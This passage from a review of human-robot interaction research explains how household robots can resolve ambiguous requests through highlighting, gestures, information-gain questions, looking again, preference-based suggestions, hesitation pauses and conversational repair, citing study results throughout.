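| Usability (0 to 100) | 65.7 | 73.3 | 76.8 |
| Trust in the robot's ability (0 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.90 | 5.40 |
| Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 29.9 | 24.1 | 19.0 |

Highlighting was significantly faster and more accurate than looking or pointing. The paper's abstract reports a 160% speedup, but based on the times, highlighting was 1.6 times as fast, meaning it took 37% less time. It was also faster on average than asking nothing, probably because the silent robot had to wait for the person to say or show more. Trials that timed out after 30 seconds counted as errors, so the 28% failure rate without questions includes timeouts as well as wrong choices.

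People rated the robots that asked questions significantly better on usability, trust and workload than the one that did not. The differences between highlighting and physical gestures all favoured highlighting but were not statistically significant. Everyone wore the headset because the system used it to track their eyes, so the ratings do not show whether people would choose to put one on for a simple request, such as asking for a mug.

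The robot's planner may have put the physical gestures at a disadvantage. It assumed that people always understood pointing, so it never allowed for someone mistaking one marker for its neighbour. For looking, it did allow for errors. The chance that a person thinks the robot is looking at object i was proportional to

1 / (dᵢ × (1 + 6α)⁶)

where dᵢ is the object's distance from the robot's face and α is the angle, in radians, between that object and the one the robot is looking at. If two mugs are each a metre from the robot's face and 10 cm apart, this gives about a 6% chance of confusing them. At 5 cm apart, the chance is 17%. The planner therefore tended to look at isolated items and to point, which takes longer, at items that were close together.

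Tran, Grant and colleagues (2021), in *Get This! ⇓ Mixed Reality Improves Robot Communication Regardless of Mental Workload*, tested highlighting on people who were busy with another task. Thirty-six people wearing a headset sorted virtual blocks into bins, and a robot interrupted them with requests to move a particular block. The robot described the block fully ("the red sphere"), gave the same description with an arrow over the block, or said only "that block" with an arrow.

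The researchers varied whether the sorting task put a heavy load on people's sight, hearing or memory. Arrows helped people respond faster to the robot's requests whatever the load, especially when a full description came with them, but did not improve accuracy or reduce the workload people reported. The results did not support the researchers' expectation that descriptions would work best when people's eyes were busy, and arrows with few words when people had a lot to hear or remember.

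The lack of an effect on accuracy is not surprising, since the full description already identified the block. The experiment did not test "that block" alone or any physical gesture, so the study by Rosen and colleagues is better evidence that highlighting prevents wrong choices. Together, the two studies suggest that a household robot should mark the mug and also ask, "The blue mug by the kettle?"

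A robot can also show a mark with a monitor or a projector. *A Comparison of Visualisation Methods for Disambiguating Verbal Requests in Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) compared a monitor, an overhead projector and a headset for asking about items on a table. According to Rosen and colleagues' summary, people found the headset most engaging but preferred the projector, which was also the most accurate. The 2018 researchers attributed the headset's results to technical limitations. A projector is also practical for a kitchen counter because everyone in the room can see the mark.

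Marking an object doesn't tell the person what the robot will do with it. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), 13 of 15 people with a headset knew where the robot was relative to them, compared with 7 of 15 with a mobile screen. But the headset gave no such advantage in understanding the robot or predicting what it would do. A robot about to throw a mug away should therefore ask "throw this away?", not just "this one?"

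### Choosing the most informative question

A robot that asks about an attribute has to decide which one. A common method is to choose the question with the highest *information gain*, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. Suppose someone asks for a mug and there are four on the counter, each equally likely to be the one they meant.

| Mug | Colour | Size | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
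| 1 | Red | Large | None |
| 2 | Blue | Large | A name |
| 3 | Blue | Small | None |
| 4 | White | Small | None |

The information gain of a question about attribute a is

IG(a) = H(before) − H(after)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For N equally likely objects, H is log₂ N bits, so four mugs give 2 bits. If the robot asks about colour, the answer is "red" or "white" half the time, which leaves no uncertainty. The other half of the time it is "blue", which leaves two mugs, or 1 bit. The average afterwards is 0.5 bits, so the gain is 1.5 bits.

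Asking about size divides the four mugs into two pairs and gains 1 bit of information. Asking about writing, or pointing at one mug and asking "this one?", separates one mug from the other three and gains only 0.81 bits.

The robot should therefore ask about colour, and then about size if the answer is "blue". This takes 1.5 questions on average. Pointing at one mug after another takes 2.25 on average and can take up to three. Lu and colleagues' robot can ask only yes-or-no questions and incurs a penalty for each one, so a long list of equally likely candidates could lead to a large total penalty.

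The best question changes when the person has pointed. In the example with mugs A, B and C, suppose A is red and the other two are blue. If all three were equally likely, asking about colour would gain 0.92 bits. But the person's gesture has already reduced the probability of A to 0.4%, so asking about colour gains only 0.04 bits, while pointing at B and asking "this one?" gains 0.93, provided the person reads the robot's gesture correctly. A robot that ignored the person's gesture when choosing a question could waste their time. Asking what an object is for, as MIEL repeatedly did, could also waste time when the candidates are two cups.

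The most informative question may also be hard to answer. In an October 2026 study, Terashima and colleagues chose between questions with equal information gain by how easy they were to answer. They asked 1,200 people to look at a picture of an object, close the picture and rank the object's attributes by how memorable and useful for identification they were. Writing and colour generally ranked high, while size came last for all six kinds of object. For cups, colour had an average rank of 1.45 and size 4.51.

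The researchers then compared three ways of writing a question with the same vision-language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, using pictures from a set of 120 scenes. People answered the questions and ranked them from easiest (1) to hardest (3).

| How the system chose the question | Target identified after one answer | Average ease rank |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote any question it liked | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model chose one attribute | 73.7% | 1.97 |
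| Information gain, with ease as tie-breaker | 88.5% | 1.36 |

The results support choosing the attribute systematically, but they do not show how much ease of answering contributed, because no version used information gain without also considering ease of answering. The wording may also have mattered, since a question is easier to answer when it lists the options. For a set of books, the model on its own asked which colour the person wanted, while the full system asked them to choose between the red, orange and white ones.

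The test by Terashima and colleagues was also favourable because it used scenes in which one well-chosen question could identify the intended object, and left out any object the model had failed to detect. Their system uses ease only to break ties, so it would prefer a hard question to an easy one that was slightly less informative. A designer could avoid this by estimating e for each attribute and penalising questions that are likely to get wrong answers.

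When two mugs are identical, asking about their appearance gives the robot no information about which one the person meant. The robot has to ask about location, point to one of the mugs, or highlight one.

### Looking again before asking

Sometimes the robot can find the missing information itself. If someone asks for the box marked "A" and the robot can't see the top of either box, it could move its camera and read the label instead of asking which one they mean.

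In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested a robot arm with a camera mounted on it. After each view, a multimodal language model decided whether to look from another position, ask a question or choose an object. They compared this method with three others that never moved the camera before choosing. Each method attempted the same nine scenarios once, with books, boxes and packets of medicine.

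| Method | Right target chosen | Questions asked in total |
|---|---|---|
| Look again, then ask if necessary | 9 of 9 | 3 |
| Ask about one candidate at a time | 7 of 9 | 9 |
| Ask about attributes seen in the first view | 7 of 9 | 8 |
| Choose without asking | 2 of 9 | 0 |

In seven scenarios, the target was in view from the start. Both methods that relied on questions also succeeded in all of these, so looking again mainly spared the person from answering questions. In one scenario, though, the robot took 16 extra views to find the first volume of a pair of books with the same title.

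In the two remaining scenarios, the target was outside the robot's first view, and neither method that relied on questions ever found it. A robot cannot ask about an object it has not seen, so looking around can be essential. In one scenario, the person wanted digestive tablets, and the robot asked, "Do you mean the black object that is a white medicine box?" The person said "yes", and the robot chose the wrong medicine. Such a confusing question also makes a wrong answer more likely.

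Looking first also improved the robot's questions. Once it had read the packets, it could ask about three medicines by name instead of describing coloured patterns. In one such exchange, the person asked for something for stomach problems. Liu and Yang counted this as resolved, but the answer could mean either the probiotic or the digestive tablets, so a robot handing over medicine should have asked again.

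The experiment had only nine scenarios, so the exact success rates mean little, and none of the requests involved pointing. Still, it supports looking before asking when someone says "pass me that". The robot should look if it is unsure what is behind the kettle, and ask if it can see both mugs clearly but doesn't know which one the person meant.

### Suggesting help based on what the person usually wants

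A request can also leave open what the robot should do. "Help me with the laundry" could mean fetching detergent or picking up a sock. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) presents a system that suggests tasks based on the person's habits. The system compares the tasks people do themselves with those they hand to the robot, and learns, for example, that someone tends to ask for help when a task involves bending down.

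The system gives each possible task a score:

overall score = relevance × preference

Relevance measures how well the task suits the situation and the person's recent activities. Preference is the estimated probability that this person would want the robot to do it. If fetching detergent scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for preference, its overall score is their product, 0.27. Picking up a sock, with 0.7 for relevance and 0.9 for preference, scores 0.63, so the robot would first ask whether it should pick up the sock.

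The researchers tested the system on videos of a person who asked for help mainly with high reaching, bending or heavy lifting, depending on the scenario. At the end, the person started a washing machine and said "help me with the laundry". At least one of the system's top two suggestions fitted both the laundry task and the kind of help the person usually asked for in 9 of 10 reaching trials, all 10 bending trials and all 10 lifting trials. Without the preference score, neither suggestion fitted the person's usual requests in 7 of the reaching trials and 6 of the lifting trials.

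The suggestions took an average of 56 to 76 seconds to generate. Using less reasoning cut this to between 20 and 24 seconds, but the success counts fell to 8, 10 and 7. Most people could answer "what would you like me to do?" much faster. The researchers created the habits and judged the suggestions themselves, so the test shows that the system can find a clear pattern but doesn't show whether people would welcome its suggestions.

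A similar preference score could help a robot interpret "pick that up" by ranking objects by how likely the person is to mean them. The robot would still need to confirm its choice, because a person who usually asks for help with heavy things may this time be pointing at something light.

### Pausing where the speaker can object

A robot can also check without asking anything, by slowing down so the speaker has time to stop it. Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, built an arm that picked up puzzle pieces on spoken instructions. When it was unsure, it moved more slowly and waited above the piece before taking it. The waiting time in seconds was

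3 × (1 − m)

where m is the gap between the probabilities of the two best candidates. With mug B at 65% and mug C at 34%, m is 0.31 and the arm would wait about 2.1 seconds. If the person objected, the system ruled out that piece and considered the others.

Eleven people watched videos of the arm and rated how confident it seemed. Their ratings followed the system's actual confidence fairly closely (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match). For a version that always moved at the same speed and waited 1.5 seconds, the correlation was 0.40. People can therefore recognise hesitation in a robot's movements, at least when asked to look for it.

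This kind of pause doesn't protect against errors the robot is confident about. If the kettle hides mug C and B's probability rises to 99.4%, the formula gives a pause of about 0.04 seconds. Before an irreversible step, the length of the pause should depend on the possible harm as well as on confidence.

Silence is also weak evidence of consent, because the speaker may have left the room. A robot told to shred a letter could hold it up where the speaker can read it and wait for a spoken "yes". If none came, it could put the letter aside.

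### Repair after a misunderstanding

If a check reveals a misunderstanding, the robot or the person has to correct it, which conversation researchers call *repair*. *Referential practices* (2016) studied repair with a museum guide robot that used speech and gestures to point out exhibits to visitors. The robot monitored whether visitors had found the right exhibit and offered more help if they seemed to have trouble.

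The help usually worked, but in small groups it could confuse visitors who were already looking at the right exhibit. They probably took a second instruction to mean that their first response was wrong, since a visitor cannot easily tell that the robot is trying to help someone else. Visitors also often pointed at the exhibit themselves to show their companions where it was.

Suppose two people are clearing a table at home, one says "put that there", and the robot has identified the mug but not the shelf. If it asks "what do you mean?", the speaker may doubt that it has the right mug and describe everything again. Asking "I have the blue mug. Which shelf?" shows the speaker that only the shelf is unclear. If the other person then points at a shelf to help, the robot has to interpret that gesture too, and it should check with the original speaker before treating it as the answer.
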